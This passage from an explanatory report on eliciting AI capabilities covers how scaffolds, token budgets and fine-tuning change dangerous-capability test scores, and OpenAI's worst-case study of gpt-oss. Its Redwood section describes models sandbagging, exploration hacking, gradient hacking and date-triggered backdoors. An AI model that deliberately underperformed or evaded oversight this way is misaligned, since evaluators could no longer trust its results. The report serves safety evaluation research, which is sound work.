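The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true maximum 72% of the time. For misuse forecasts that went from 900 prompts to 90,000, the figure was 86%. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. In a smaller, more realistic experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled whole answers and checked them for a telltale keyword. They correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the best prompt would work more than half the time.

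This is useful evidence that a developer can anticipate some behaviours before seeing them. But the experiments extrapolated by a factor of 1,000 at most, and a widely used model receives billions of queries. A fit to ten points also depends heavily on which prompts are in the sample. More importantly for capability tests, the small and large sets of prompts came from the same source, and nobody adapted a prompt after seeing it fail. An attacker who adapts prompts draws from a different source, so the fitted line may not apply. The target answers were also short pieces of information, so it is unclear whether the method would work for a long task, such as developing an exploit over hundreds of steps.

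Researchers can estimate the probability of much rarer events if they fix the prompt, though each estimate then applies only to that prompt. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) alter a model's parameters until the rare output becomes common, sample from the altered model, and weight each sample by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the altered one. They estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion. In their most easily checked experiments, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling for events rarer than one in ten million. They used two small models, the larger with 2.6 billion parameters, because checking the estimates takes so many samples.

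### How much a failed search should change a belief

People often answer a negative test result with the saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. As a general rule this is wrong. If a search would probably have found something, then finding nothing is evidence that it isn't there, and Bayes' theorem gives the amount. Let π be the prior probability that the model has the capability, and let d be the test's power, the probability that the elicitation would find the capability if it existed. If there are no false positives, the probability that the model has the capability after a failed test is

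π(1 − d) / [π(1 − d) + (1 − π)].

If 300 of 1,000 models have the capability, the prior probability is 30%. An elicitation with a power of 80% finds an existing capability 80% of the time, so it misses 60 of the 300. The other 700 models also fail, so 60 of the 760 models that fail, or about 8%, have the capability. With a power of 40%, the elicitation misses 180, and the share rises to 180 of 880, or about 20%. A failure is therefore much stronger evidence of absence in the first case. With no power at all, the probability stays at 30%, and only then is the saying strictly true. Reducing the probability to below 1% takes a power of about 98%.

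False positives make little difference here. If a tenth of the incapable models passed by luck or through faulty grading, the 8% would become 9%.

Two people with different priors will still disagree after a model fails the test. If the test has a power of 80%, someone who started at 5% ends at 1%, and someone who started at 30% ends at 8%. But they can agree on the strength of the evidence, because the failure multiplies the odds of capability by 1 − d, or 0.2, for both of them. A tester can therefore report the power and leave the prior to the reader.

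Repeating the test adds less power than one might expect. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the tester's procedure can bring out the capability, and that if it can, it does so in 1% of runs. After 300 runs the power is 0.4 × 0.95, or 38%, and a failure leaves a 21% probability that the model is capable. A million more runs would raise the power only to 40% and lower that probability only to 20%. If a second team used a different procedure, with an independent 40% chance of finding the capability, and also failed, the probability would fall to 13%. It would fall less if the second team tried much the same things as the first.

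Researchers can measure a search's power, which is its chance of finding a capability the model has, by hiding known capabilities in models and counting how often the search finds them. A series of failures doesn't reveal this power, because weak and strong searches both find nothing in an incapable model.

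## How prompts, tools and token budgets change the result

In 2024 Meta published CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark that includes tests of whether language models can find and exploit memory errors in small programs. The models did badly, and Meta's researchers concluded that the language models of the time were unlikely to disrupt cyberattack or defence. Project Zero, a Google team that hunts for security flaws, then reran some of the tests with a different setup. On the buffer overflow tasks, which require the model to make a program write past the end of a block of memory, GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 0.05 to 1.00 without further training.

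Glazunov and Brand (2024) call this setup Naptime. Meta had shown the model a whole source file and required an answer in a fixed format, with no room to write out reasoning. Naptime gave the model a code browser, a Python interpreter and a debugger, let it take up to 16 steps per attempt, and automatically checked whether each answer worked. GPT-4 Turbo also needed ten attempts per task to reach a score of 1.00.

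Glazunov and Brand also ran Meta's prompt repeatedly, which separates the effect of extra attempts from the effect of the tools. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.20 in 20 attempts with Meta's prompt and 0.71 in a single attempt with Naptime. On a harder set of memory-corruption tasks, the tools made little difference in a single attempt. Naptime scored 0.36, compared with 0.32 for Meta's prompt once Glazunov and Brand had improved crash detection. With 20 attempts each, Naptime scored 0.76 and Meta's prompt scored 0.42. Some of these tasks turned out to have an unintended easy solution, and removing it cut the scores to 0.55 and 0.32.

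The wording of the prompt also affected the scores. Neither Meta's prompt nor Naptime's included an instruction to exploit a memory error. When Glazunov and Brand added a sentence telling the model to find and exploit a vulnerability, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score after 20 attempts rose from 0.26 to 0.72. The rerun overturned Meta's scores but not necessarily its forecast, since Glazunov and Brand still thought that these tools needed substantial progress before they would affect the daily work of security researchers, which largely consists of finding the right places to look.

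METR found a much smaller effect in 2024, when it tried to estimate how far later improvements might raise a model's score. It tested versions of GPT-4 on 195 tasks, including programming, system administration and web research. In METR's simplest scaffold, the base model succeeded on 5% of the tasks, and the version OpenAI had trained to follow instructions and use tools succeeded on 30%. METR then worked extensively on prompts, tools and a second model that picked the best of eight proposed actions at each step. This raised the score to 38%, but the increase from 30% was not statistically significant.

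Most of the gain therefore came from OpenAI's training, which changed the weights (the model's parameters). METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to improve a model dramatically after its developer has trained it competently for this kind of work, though METR still expected substantial room for improvement. A poor scaffold can also easily make a model perform worse. With the same model, two popular open-source scaffolds, AutoGPT and a LangChain agent, did noticeably worse than METR's simplest scaffold.

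The two results are compatible because they started from very different setups. Meta's prompt prevented the model from reasoning or running code, while METR's simplest scaffold allowed both. A low score from a very restrictive setup leaves more room for improvement than the same score from a competent one.

### The same model at 70% and 100%

Large gaps also occur with recent models and carefully built benchmarks. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, puts a model into small interactive games without telling it the rules or the goal. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026), OpenAI reported that its model GPT-5.6 Sol did far better when the scaffold kept the model's reasoning from one request to the next and compacted long conversations, replacing the earlier part with a shorter version. In one game, no frontier model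 on the official leaderboard had solved more than the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with these two settings.

The foundation then tested OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, both ways. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it scored 62.7% with the standard harness, or scaffold, in which a model carries forward only the notes it selects. It scored 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning and used compaction. That run cost $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the run with the standard harness.

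GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% in November 2026, but only with the adapted setup (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). On the standard harness it scored 70.3%, according to an ARC Prize figure that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

A headline about the earlier model, The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, overstates the harness's role. The adapter lets the model reuse its own earlier work but doesn't supply solutions. By the definition of capability given earlier, both scores are results for the same model under different elicitation procedures, and the higher one is better evidence of what it can do. The standard harness is useful for comparing models under identical conditions, but anyone who used its score as an upper limit for GPT-6.2 Astra would have been wrong by 30 percentage points.

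Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, compared scaffolds under more controlled conditions. GAIA consists of general-assistant tasks that involve browsing the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. Starace gave 139 of them to five models, with three attempts each, in three scaffolds. The first was a simple loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting. The second had the model play three roles (planner, actor and rater), and the third had it write a plan before carrying it out. No scaffold was best for every model. On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% with the simple loop and 84% with the three roles. GPT-5.5's scores differed by at most 6 points between scaffolds. Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the Claude models tested, did far worse on the easier tasks when it had to plan first.

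The 28-point gap for Opus probably overstates the effect of the scaffold's structure. The simple loop also had different tools. It had a web browser instead of a search tool, and it had no text editor. The other two scaffolds shared a set of tools, and their estimated effects on Opus were nearly equal, so the tools may explain much of the gap. The 28-point figure also excludes runs that crashed because of a software fault affecting Anthropic's models. Counting those runs as failures reduces the gap to 14 points. Starace kept extended reasoning off throughout, and turning it on could change the results.

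Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold. This was true of the three Claude models on the easier tasks, where the elicitation gap was 25 points for the least capable model, 13 for the next and 3 for the most capable. On the harder tasks the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, so testers can't assume that the gap will close as models improve.

### Which failures to repair

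Testers can't try every scaffold, so they have to decide from the transcripts which failures deserve more work. METR asks them in its guidelines to classify each failure as spurious, real or a trade-off.

A spurious failure is one that has little to do with the model's capabilities. For example, a bug may cut off the instructions, the model may refuse on ethical grounds, or it may submit an answer without checking it while most of its token budget remains. An attentive person with no expertise in the subject could spot and correct such a failure. The error also tends to go in the same direction each time, and one fix works for nearly all tasks.

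A real failure has no obvious fix. The model may misunderstand a difficult technical concept, or struggle to use information it read earlier. A trade-off failure is easy to fix for the task at hand, but the fix could hurt performance on other tasks. For instance, an agent that checks every step may run out of tokens, but if the tester tells it to check less, it may make more mistakes elsewhere.

In METR's procedure, the tester practises on a development set of tasks and keeps a separate test set for the final score. On the development set, the tester finds the most important causes of failure, tries to remove them by improving the scaffold or training the model, and runs the tasks again. The tester can stop after fixing every spurious failure and dealing with all the other major types. If new types keep appearing, dealing with the five most important is enough.

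On the test set, the tester still repairs spurious failures or counts those runs as successes. Real failures count as failures, provided the tester made a good-faith effort to fix that type during development. For failures that involve trade-offs, the tester may either repair each one as if it were spurious or look for a general solution on the development set and accept whatever failures remain. Without a separate test set, a tester could keep adjusting the scaffold until it suited the tasks used for development, and would learn little about other tasks.

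The tester then explains every remaining failure in a report and states that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically. METR suggests checking this statement by having another team try to beat the score.

That check is important because whether a failure has "no obvious repair" depends on the tester's knowledge as well as on the model. METR's list of real failures included difficulty fitting all the information needed for a long task into the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. By 2026 compaction dealt with much of this problem, and the AI Security Institute's free testing software included it. Newer models are also better at long tasks, so compaction doesn't explain all of the improvement. But a tester who followed the guidelines in 2024 would have counted these failures as real, even though a better scaffold would have prevented some of them.

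### The AI Security Institute's study of token budgets

METR classes a failure as spurious when an incorrect token limit stops the run too early. To know whether a limit is too low, a tester has to try higher ones. The AI Security Institute (AISI) did this on a large scale in 2026.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, report results for 12 models and seven benchmarks, although only two of the models took all seven. Six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, took the five main benchmarks:

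- TerminalBench, which consists of tasks on a command line
- SWE-Bench Pro, which tests software engineering
- FrontierMath, which tests expert-level mathematics
- the hard part of HealthBench, which tests responses in medical conversations
- Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which asks expert questions from many disciplines

The researchers added earlier AISI results from two cybersecurity tests. Ten models had tried 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which the model must break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. Five had tried The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network.

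The token limit for a run ranged from 5 million to 30 million across the main benchmarks. When a conversation grew past 130,000 tokens, the scaffold replaced the earlier part with a summary. The model could submit up to 999 answers, but the run ended if it gave essentially the same answer three times in a row. In half the runs, the model received only a message that its answer had been saved. In the other half, it learned whether its answer was correct (or, on HealthBench, its partial score), and the run ended once it gave a fully correct answer. Each model attempted each task five times under each condition.

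A run counted as a success if any of its answers was correct, even if the model later replaced that answer with a wrong one. This reasonably measures what someone could achieve if they can check answers, for example by seeing whether an exploit works, but it is too generous for someone who has to trust the model's final answer. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer in runs without feedback, success rates fell on most of the benchmarks.

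The table compares the top of the usual budget range with the study's budget. The gains are averages across the six models, with both feedback conditions combined.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Study's budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) | Curves at the study's limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | Rising for all six models |
| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | Rising for some models, flat for others |
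| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | Flat for the two oldest models, mostly rising for newer ones |
| HLE | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | Mostly flat, but only after the usual budget |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | Flat for all six within the usual budget |

The gains on the software benchmarks are small because the comparison starts from budgets that were already large. AISI's summary of this research, *More compute, more capability*, reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. The gains on FrontierMath and HLE varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath result covers only 12 problems. On the cybersecurity tests, success was still rising at 50 million tokens for all ten models on the capture-the-flag tasks, and at 100 million tokens for three of the five models on The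 Last Ones.

Letting a model submit more than one answer raised scores on all five main benchmarks, by between 6 points on FrontierMath and 17 on HLE. Feedback made the largest difference on HLE, where repeated submissions added 25 points if the model learned whether each answer was right and 9 points if it didn't. Feedback helped less on SWE-Bench Pro and had no statistically significant effect on the other three. Such feedback is realistic for code and cyberattacks, because running a program shows whether it works. It is less realistic for expert questions, because someone who could mark the answers would seldom need to ask the model.

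How a tester divides a token budget also affects the result. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten shorter runs that used the same total number of tokens, and counted the ten as a success if any of them succeeded. Dividing the budget raised the success rate by 19 points on HLE but by only 3 on FrontierMath, where a short run often ends before the model has made much progress. Three of the newest models did worse on FrontierMath with ten short runs than with one long run.

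Newer models gained more from large budgets, mainly because they solved harder tasks and solved them more consistently. On four of the six benchmarks in this part of the analysis, they used fewer tokens for the tasks they could solve. A test with a small budget can therefore miss more of a new model's ability than of an old one's. McFadyen and colleagues regard their results as a conservative lower bound, because they used one simple scaffold and didn't tailor it to any benchmark.

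### Why a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks

Cybersecurity tests give the clearest evidence that a small token budget can hide what a model can do. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and the company Irregular report that models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The success rate rose by about the same amount each time the budget doubled. With the 50-million-token limit, runs cost about $10 on average and always less than $60.

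*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (Folkerts et al., 2026) reports that raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved results on The Last Ones by up to 59%. The paper notes that the operator needs no particular technical skill to do this. Building a better scaffold takes knowledge, but anyone with enough money can use a larger token budget. A test with a small budget is therefore especially likely to underestimate what a novice attacker with some money could do with the model.

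Small budgets affect long tasks most because an agent needs more tokens for work that takes people longer. AISI found that the smallest number of tokens any agent had needed to solve a task rose steadily with the time the task takes people, across 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks. If a one-hour task needs a million tokens and the requirement grows in proportion to length, then with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, every run on a task longer than two and a half hours fails, however capable the model is.

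The exact relationship between task length and token use is less certain. AISI says that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions, and a week's work billions. It also reports a power law with an exponent of about 0.7 to 1.0. If that means tokens as a function of time, an hour-long task should need at most 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task, but the examples rise faster than that. Individual tasks also vary considerably around the trend, and the comparison can include only tasks that some agent solved.

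The token limit strongly affects estimates of a model's time horizon, which AISI calculates at an 80% success rate. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated horizon of the most capable models from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. The 14-hour estimate is uncertain because it relies on extrapolation. In an earlier post, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI reported that the longest task in the suite took 12 hours and only six tasks took eight hours or more.

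The token budget also changes how fast models seem to improve. For models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If the slope was measured on a logarithmic scale, a horizon that appeared to double every eight months at the smaller budget would appear to double every five months at the larger one.

AISI kept the 2.5-million-token limit so that it could compare models over time, and acknowledged that the limit understated what the models could do. It also kept the limit because the newest models succeeded so often without it that AISI could not calculate a time horizon. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks every time under the limit, and also solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit.

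A fixed token limit keeps conditions the same for every model, but it lowers newer models' scores more because they make better use of extra tokens. This makes progress look slower. A score from a run that stopped early is a lower bound on a model's dangerous capabilities, even if it is the best score for comparing that model with its predecessors.

### What a plateau shows

Raising the token budget until the score stops improving gives better evidence of a limit than testing at a single budget, because a lack of tokens no longer seems to explain the failures under that procedure. But the plateau may come from the scaffold, the scoring or the way the tester uses the tokens, and another procedure may get a higher score.

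In the Naptime experiment, Glazunov and Brand repeatedly ran GPT-4 Turbo on the buffer overflow tasks with Meta's original prompt, and every success was a partial solution worth half a mark. They therefore expected the score to level off at about 0.50, however many attempts they made. With tools, the same model reached 1.00.

Whether a curve counts as flat depends on the definition. McFadyen and colleagues look at the last doubling of the budget and calculate

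g = [y(B) − y(B/2)] / log₁₀ 2,

where B is the largest budget and y is the score in percentage points. This converts the gain from the last doubling into a gain per tenfold increase. They call the remaining growth weak if g is below 1.

Each curve for a model on FrontierMath represents 60 runs, five on each of 12 problems. One extra success would raise the score by 1.7 points and make g about 5.5, so the curve is flat only if no run first succeeded in the second half of the budget. Even if none of the 60 runs did, the formula from the previous section gives an upper limit of about 5% on the share that would succeed at that stage. The true uncertainty is larger because runs on the same problem tend to succeed or fail together.

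Testers can also mistake steady improvement for a plateau. If success rises by the same amount with every doubling of the token budget, raising the budget from 10 million to 11 million tokens adds only about a seventh as much as raising it to 20 million. A tester who raises the budget in small equal steps will see the gains shrink and may stop too soon. To avoid this, testers should multiply the budget at each step, for example by doubling it.

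HealthBench is the strongest case of a plateau in AISI's study. All six models levelled off within 16,000 tokens, and a budget of 10 million added 0.3 points on average. But the flat part of the curve mostly reflects runs that had already stopped. In the condition without feedback, every run ended before using its full budget because the model kept repeating its answer.

Two other ways of using the models gave large gains. For these comparisons, McFadyen and colleagues counted an answer as a success if it scored at or above roughly the median for the whole experiment. Taking the best of a model's submissions instead of its first raised the success rate by 14 percentage points. Splitting a budget between ten separate runs and taking the best result raised the success rate from 50% to 78%.

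These gains partly depend on the grader. The researchers used a language model to score each answer against criteria written by physicians, and took the highest score. A doctor might be able to choose the best of ten answers, but a patient probably couldn't. The results show that the models can produce better answers than a single run suggests, but not that every user could get them.

McFadyen and colleagues could not tell why longer runs didn't help on HealthBench. The models may have lacked medical knowledge, the grader may have missed further improvement, or the scaffold may have suited the task poorly. The models also had no tools, so they couldn't look anything up. The plateau is good evidence that continuing the same conversation in the same scaffold wouldn't help much, but it doesn't rule out better results with a medical database, a different prompt or more variety between attempts.

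A plateau found with one generation of models and scaffolds may not hold for the next. METR's agents in 2024 had stopped improving by 500,000 tokens, and until recently AISI and Irregular also found that extra budget rarely changed the results. In their later tests, recent models made productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. On The Last Ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the newer Claude Mythos Preview both levelled off, but McFadyen and colleagues think they did so for different reasons. Sonnet 4.5 seemed unable to get further, while Mythos Preview had already completed most of the steps.

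Irregular suggests choosing a budget by cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost is high at small budgets, where almost nothing succeeds, falls as the budget grows, and eventually rises again as runs that will never succeed use up more tokens. The budget with the lowest cost per success suits someone who wants results cheaply, but it is not a safe place to stop when trying to rule out a dangerous capability, because an attacker who needs only one success may be willing to pay more.

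AISI is trying to find what it calls a minimum informative budget by checking whether a larger budget still lets the model solve new tasks. Finding one would make a negative result more convincing, especially if several different scaffolds levelled off at about the same score. If they levelled off at different scores, the lower scores would not be the model's limit.

### Weak setups in published research

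Readers often can't tell whether a published score came from a restrictive setup. McFadyen and colleagues collected 61 sources that reported results on their main benchmarks, including papers, developers' announcements and leaderboards. Of these, 69% gave no token budget and 77% gave no time limit. More than half didn't say how many separate runs each task received.

Another problem is that academic papers test old or weaker models. In their audit of published evaluations, Gringras and Salahshoor compared the best model in each paper with the best one publicly available when the researchers ran their tests. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks and on which GPT-5 scores 150. The median paper's best model was 10.45 points behind, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap grew by about 4 points a year.

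The size of this gap is less certain than its direction. Only 18.4% of the papers whose full text was available gave a test date. For the others, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed testing happened 180 days before publication. The median gap fell to 3.83 points if they assumed a full year instead, and rose to 14.84 if they assumed no delay. Among the 746 papers that stated a date and tested a model with an index score, the median gap was 3.52 points. These papers may differ from the rest in other ways, since researchers who report the date may take more care in choosing a model.

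Papers reported tool access even less often. Only 5.6% of the full-text papers on models that could use tools reported whether the researchers had provided any. Just 36 of 3,052 papers reported all the settings that applied to their model, such as prompts, tools, reasoning and scaffold. Without this information, other researchers can't tell which elicitation procedures were tried before a negative result, or which ones to try next.

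Gringras and Salahshoor found that papers with negative conclusions tested models no further behind the frontier than papers with positive ones did, which suggests that old models weren't producing many of the negative findings. This comparison doesn't test whether weak setups were responsible, because a researcher can use the newest model and still give it no tools, too few tokens or a poor prompt.

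## Fine-tuning as a stronger search for capabilities

When a tester rewrites a prompt, the new score shows whether the change helped, but not what to change next. Training by gradient descent provides that information. The tester gives the model a task with a correct answer and measures the loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model assigned to that answer. The training program then calculates, for every parameter at once, whether raising or lowering it slightly would have made the answer more likely. It adjusts all the parameters slightly in the better direction and moves on to the next example.

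Training can improve a model's performance on a task even when the model failed every attempt beforehand. Suppose one model would give the correct answer once in a million attempts and another once in a billion. Both would almost certainly fail all of 300 attempts, so a tester who only sampled answers could not tell them apart. Training on the correct answer would start to raise its probability in both models.

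In METR's 2024 experiment with GPT-4, OpenAI's own training added far more than METR's later work on prompts and tools.

### Three ways to train a model for a test

The lightest option is to make a helpful-only model. The developer takes a model that refuses harmful requests and trains it further, rewarding it for complying. Testers then prompt it as usual, and can use the same model to test many capabilities. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, reduced refusals of unsafe prompts to almost zero this way without lowering the model's scores on general benchmarks. This training mostly removes refusal as a reason for failure, but it doesn't make the model practise the task.

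In supervised fine-tuning, people or a stronger model write good solutions to a set of tasks. Training then raises the probability of each token in those solutions, given the tokens before it. The model learns to work the way its demonstrators did, without having to find solutions itself during training. The tester then measures its performance on tasks it did not see in training.

Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations. The model attempts each task, and a program or a person scores the result. Training makes the steps in high-scoring attempts more likely and those in low-scoring attempts less likely. The tester only has to recognise a good result, so the model may find strategies that nobody would have thought to demonstrate. However, the model must sometimes succeed for this to work. If it succeeds once in 10,000 attempts and the score gives no partial credit, nearly every batch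 contains only failures, which leaves training nothing to reinforce.

### Redwood Research's argument

A model might do worse in a test than in real use because something about the test suppresses its ability. Redwood Research lists three possible causes. The model may be sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming. It may still avoid harmful tasks despite helpful-only training. Or it may imitate what a person would do even though it could do better.

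A developer that only prompts a helpful-only model has to argue that none of these causes matters. Helpful-only training should remove an aversion to harm, because the aversion will show up on many training tasks. Sandbagging may be confined to a few important tasks that this training doesn't cover, so the developer needs separate evidence that sandbagging is unlikely. Redwood suggests checking whether the model can work out that sandbagging would help it, whether its scores follow the trend of earlier models, and whether it does better on easy tasks than on hard ones. A model that sandbags on a few tasks leaves a noticeable dip in its scores, and if it sandbags on many, the engineers trying to improve the model will probably train the behaviour away.

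This evidence has weak points. Redwood judged that models at the time could barely reason their way to sandbagging, but that judgement doesn't apply to more capable models. The other two checks need an expected score for comparison, and nobody has one for some skills, such as a model's ability to manipulate its own internal activity to fool a monitoring tool.

Developers can avoid relying on such evidence by training the model on the dangerous task itself, or on tasks like it. Redwood breaks the case for this approach into three claims:

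1. If the model underperforms in the test, it also underperforms on the training tasks.
2. The training signal penalises underperformance.
3. Training removes the underperformance that it penalises.

If all three hold, the trained model's score should be close to the best it would do in use.

The first claim is most plausible when the training and test tasks are random samples from one large collection. Dangerous tasks are usually too scarce for that. Redwood imagines a developer who has ten such tasks, trains on five and tests on the other five. If the model sandbags on only one task, such as colluding with another AI system, there is an even chance that this task is in the test half, where training doesn't directly address the sandbagging.

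Fine-tuning can fail to reveal a capability even when the training tasks match the test tasks. During supervised training the model predicts text that someone else wrote, while in the test it continues its own. A model that can recognise its own writing could therefore imitate the demonstrations faithfully and still underperform when it writes alone. A developer can make it harder for the model to do this by using demonstrations that switch irregularly between the model's text and a person's.

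The second claim fails for supervised training if the model's best strategy is better than its demonstrators'. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts. Training them to imitate the experts might have made them worse. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, which tested elicitation on deliberately hidden skills, likewise warns that fine-tuning may be unreliable if the model's hidden skill exceeds the demonstrators' skill.

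The claim fails when human graders can't distinguish the model's best work from worse work. Training may then teach the model to exploit the graders' mistakes. Developers can partly compensate by giving graders much more time than the model had, such as a week to assess what an agent produced in five minutes. An automatic score removes the need for graders, but the number of possible strategies may be too large to search. For example, there are many ways to hide a message in ordinary text, and testers may be unable to guess which ones suit a particular model.

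The third claim assumes that underperformance is often easy to remove. If a model fails because it reasons that it should look weak, gradient descent can lower the loss by suppressing that reasoning. This should take few examples, just as removing refusals does. But a developer may lack even those few demonstrations, and occasional sandbagging may persist because it barely affects the average loss.

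Training may also fail to converge on a good solution. Redwood imagines a model that learns over a month of work by updating an internal memory. It might have gained this ability by generalising from shorter periods, while attempts to train it directly over a month failed. Methods for training networks with such a memory are known to have trouble with long sequences. The developer would then see training fail, even though the model might learn well in use.

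Reinforcement learning can also fail through exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying the strategies that would earn a high score, so training never reinforces them. Redwood thinks developers can often counter this by telling the model which strategy to try and checking that it does. A more speculative risk is gradient hacking, in which the model interferes with the training process. Redwood worries more about ordinary failures, such as weak demonstrations and poor convergence, and concludes that how well elicitation works is an empirical question.

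### OpenAI's worst-case study

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and a smaller model as open-weight models, which anyone can download and train further. Before the release, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned a near-final version of the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

The researchers assumed an attacker with machine-learning expertise, good training infrastructure, relevant data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They mainly used reinforcement learning. One stage trained the model to stop refusing requests. For biology, they also trained it to use a web browser and had it practise on specialist material. For cybersecurity, they trained it to solve 264 capture-the-flag challenges using a command line and a browser.

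OpenAI wanted to know whether fine-tuning could take gpt-oss to the "High" threshold in its safety framework. In biology, a model reaches this threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The researchers mainly compared gpt-oss with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below High in both fields. In biology, they also compared it with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, to see how much it would add to what people could already download.

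Fine-tuning substantially raised many of gpt-oss's biology scores. The released version scored zero on a set of long questions about biological threats because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version beat the expert baseline. Some of the improvement on the biology tests came from removing refusals and some from greater capability. The fine-tuned model still scored below the experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even after training aimed at that weakness. It beat o3 by one point on one of the four internal tests and trailed it on the other three. On four outside tests, run with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average.

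Training had little effect in cybersecurity. The score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, but the gain was within the margin of error and the score remained below o3's. No model completed any of five simulated network attacks without hints. The original model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. The browser didn't help much either. The fine-tuned model didn't try to use it in 74% of cases and found something useful in only 4%. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up too soon on a promising approach.

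Wallace and colleagues also tried supervised training and letting the model choose among several possible next steps. Neither improved results by more than four percentage points. They estimated from a fitted curve that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker searching open-source code on their own computer could make that many attempts, but doing so on a live system would probably attract attention.

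According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either field. Wallace and colleagues thought the release might add to the biological capabilities available in open models, but only slightly. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

### How much the study established

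This was a much stronger search than prompting the released model would have been, but it did not establish a literal worst case. The model card describes the capture-the-flag results as probable lower bounds because better scaffolds or elicitation could raise them substantially. Wallace and colleagues list several ways they may have fallen short. Their training sets were small and included no real, previously unknown software flaws. They also used simple scaffolds and did not restore the material on hazardous biology that OpenAI had filtered out of the model's original training data.

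OpenAI's o4-mini matched gpt-oss on general benchmarks but was trained on about twice as much of some kinds of biological data. After the same training to reduce refusals, it did no better than gpt-oss on the biology tests. This suggests that putting the missing data back into gpt-oss's training would not bring quick gains, but nobody tried it.

The first claim in Redwood's argument is also doubtful for the simulated attacks. The cybersecurity training used short contest challenges, while the attacks required the model to explore a network and link many steps. A score of zero on the attacks is therefore weak evidence of how well the model would have done after training on similar attacks.

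The comparison with the other open-weight models is biased in the opposite direction. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune those models, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could do with them and overestimated how much gpt-oss added.

METR (2025) reviewed the method before the release and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI reported adopting nine of them. It considered only suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days, and did not ask METR whether releasing the model was wise. The assumed type of attacker also did not include some people with more resources. For example, a biology start-up might retrain the model extensively for its own purposes and publish the result, which others could then misuse.

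METR's main remaining concern was the threshold for classifying a model as High. It had asked for clear criteria, and OpenAI replied that it had registered thresholds internally in advance, but it did not share them or the reasoning behind them. The threshold matters because the finding about gpt-oss relies on the earlier judgement that o3 was below High. In biology, o3 had already beaten the expert baselines on three of four tests, all except ProtocolQA, which asks models to find errors in laboratory protocols. Outsiders can't check whether falling short on that test is enough to keep a model below High.

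OpenAI also received advice from SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang. The three reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. It declined to generate several attempts on every test and keep the best one, because it expected little extra gain. Even if that expectation was reasonable, skipping this step was an odd choice in a search for the worst case.

Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel argue in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that OpenAI based the decision on a moving target and internal frameworks, without external oversight. The target did move during the study, which first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528. Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 then came out and made gpt-oss's biological capabilities look less exceptional. Wallace and colleagues themselves warn that a series of releases, each only slightly better than the last, could take open models past a dangerous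 level. METR and the other outside reviewers scrutinised the method but had no power over the release.

### Revealing a skill or teaching it

With enough training, a developer can give a model a skill it lacked. Redwood's example is a model that behaves harmfully only when its prompt contains the date 2024. Even GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, could probably learn to do this. If a tester trained a model this way and then reported that the model could evade safety tests, the result would reflect the training more than the original model's abilities.

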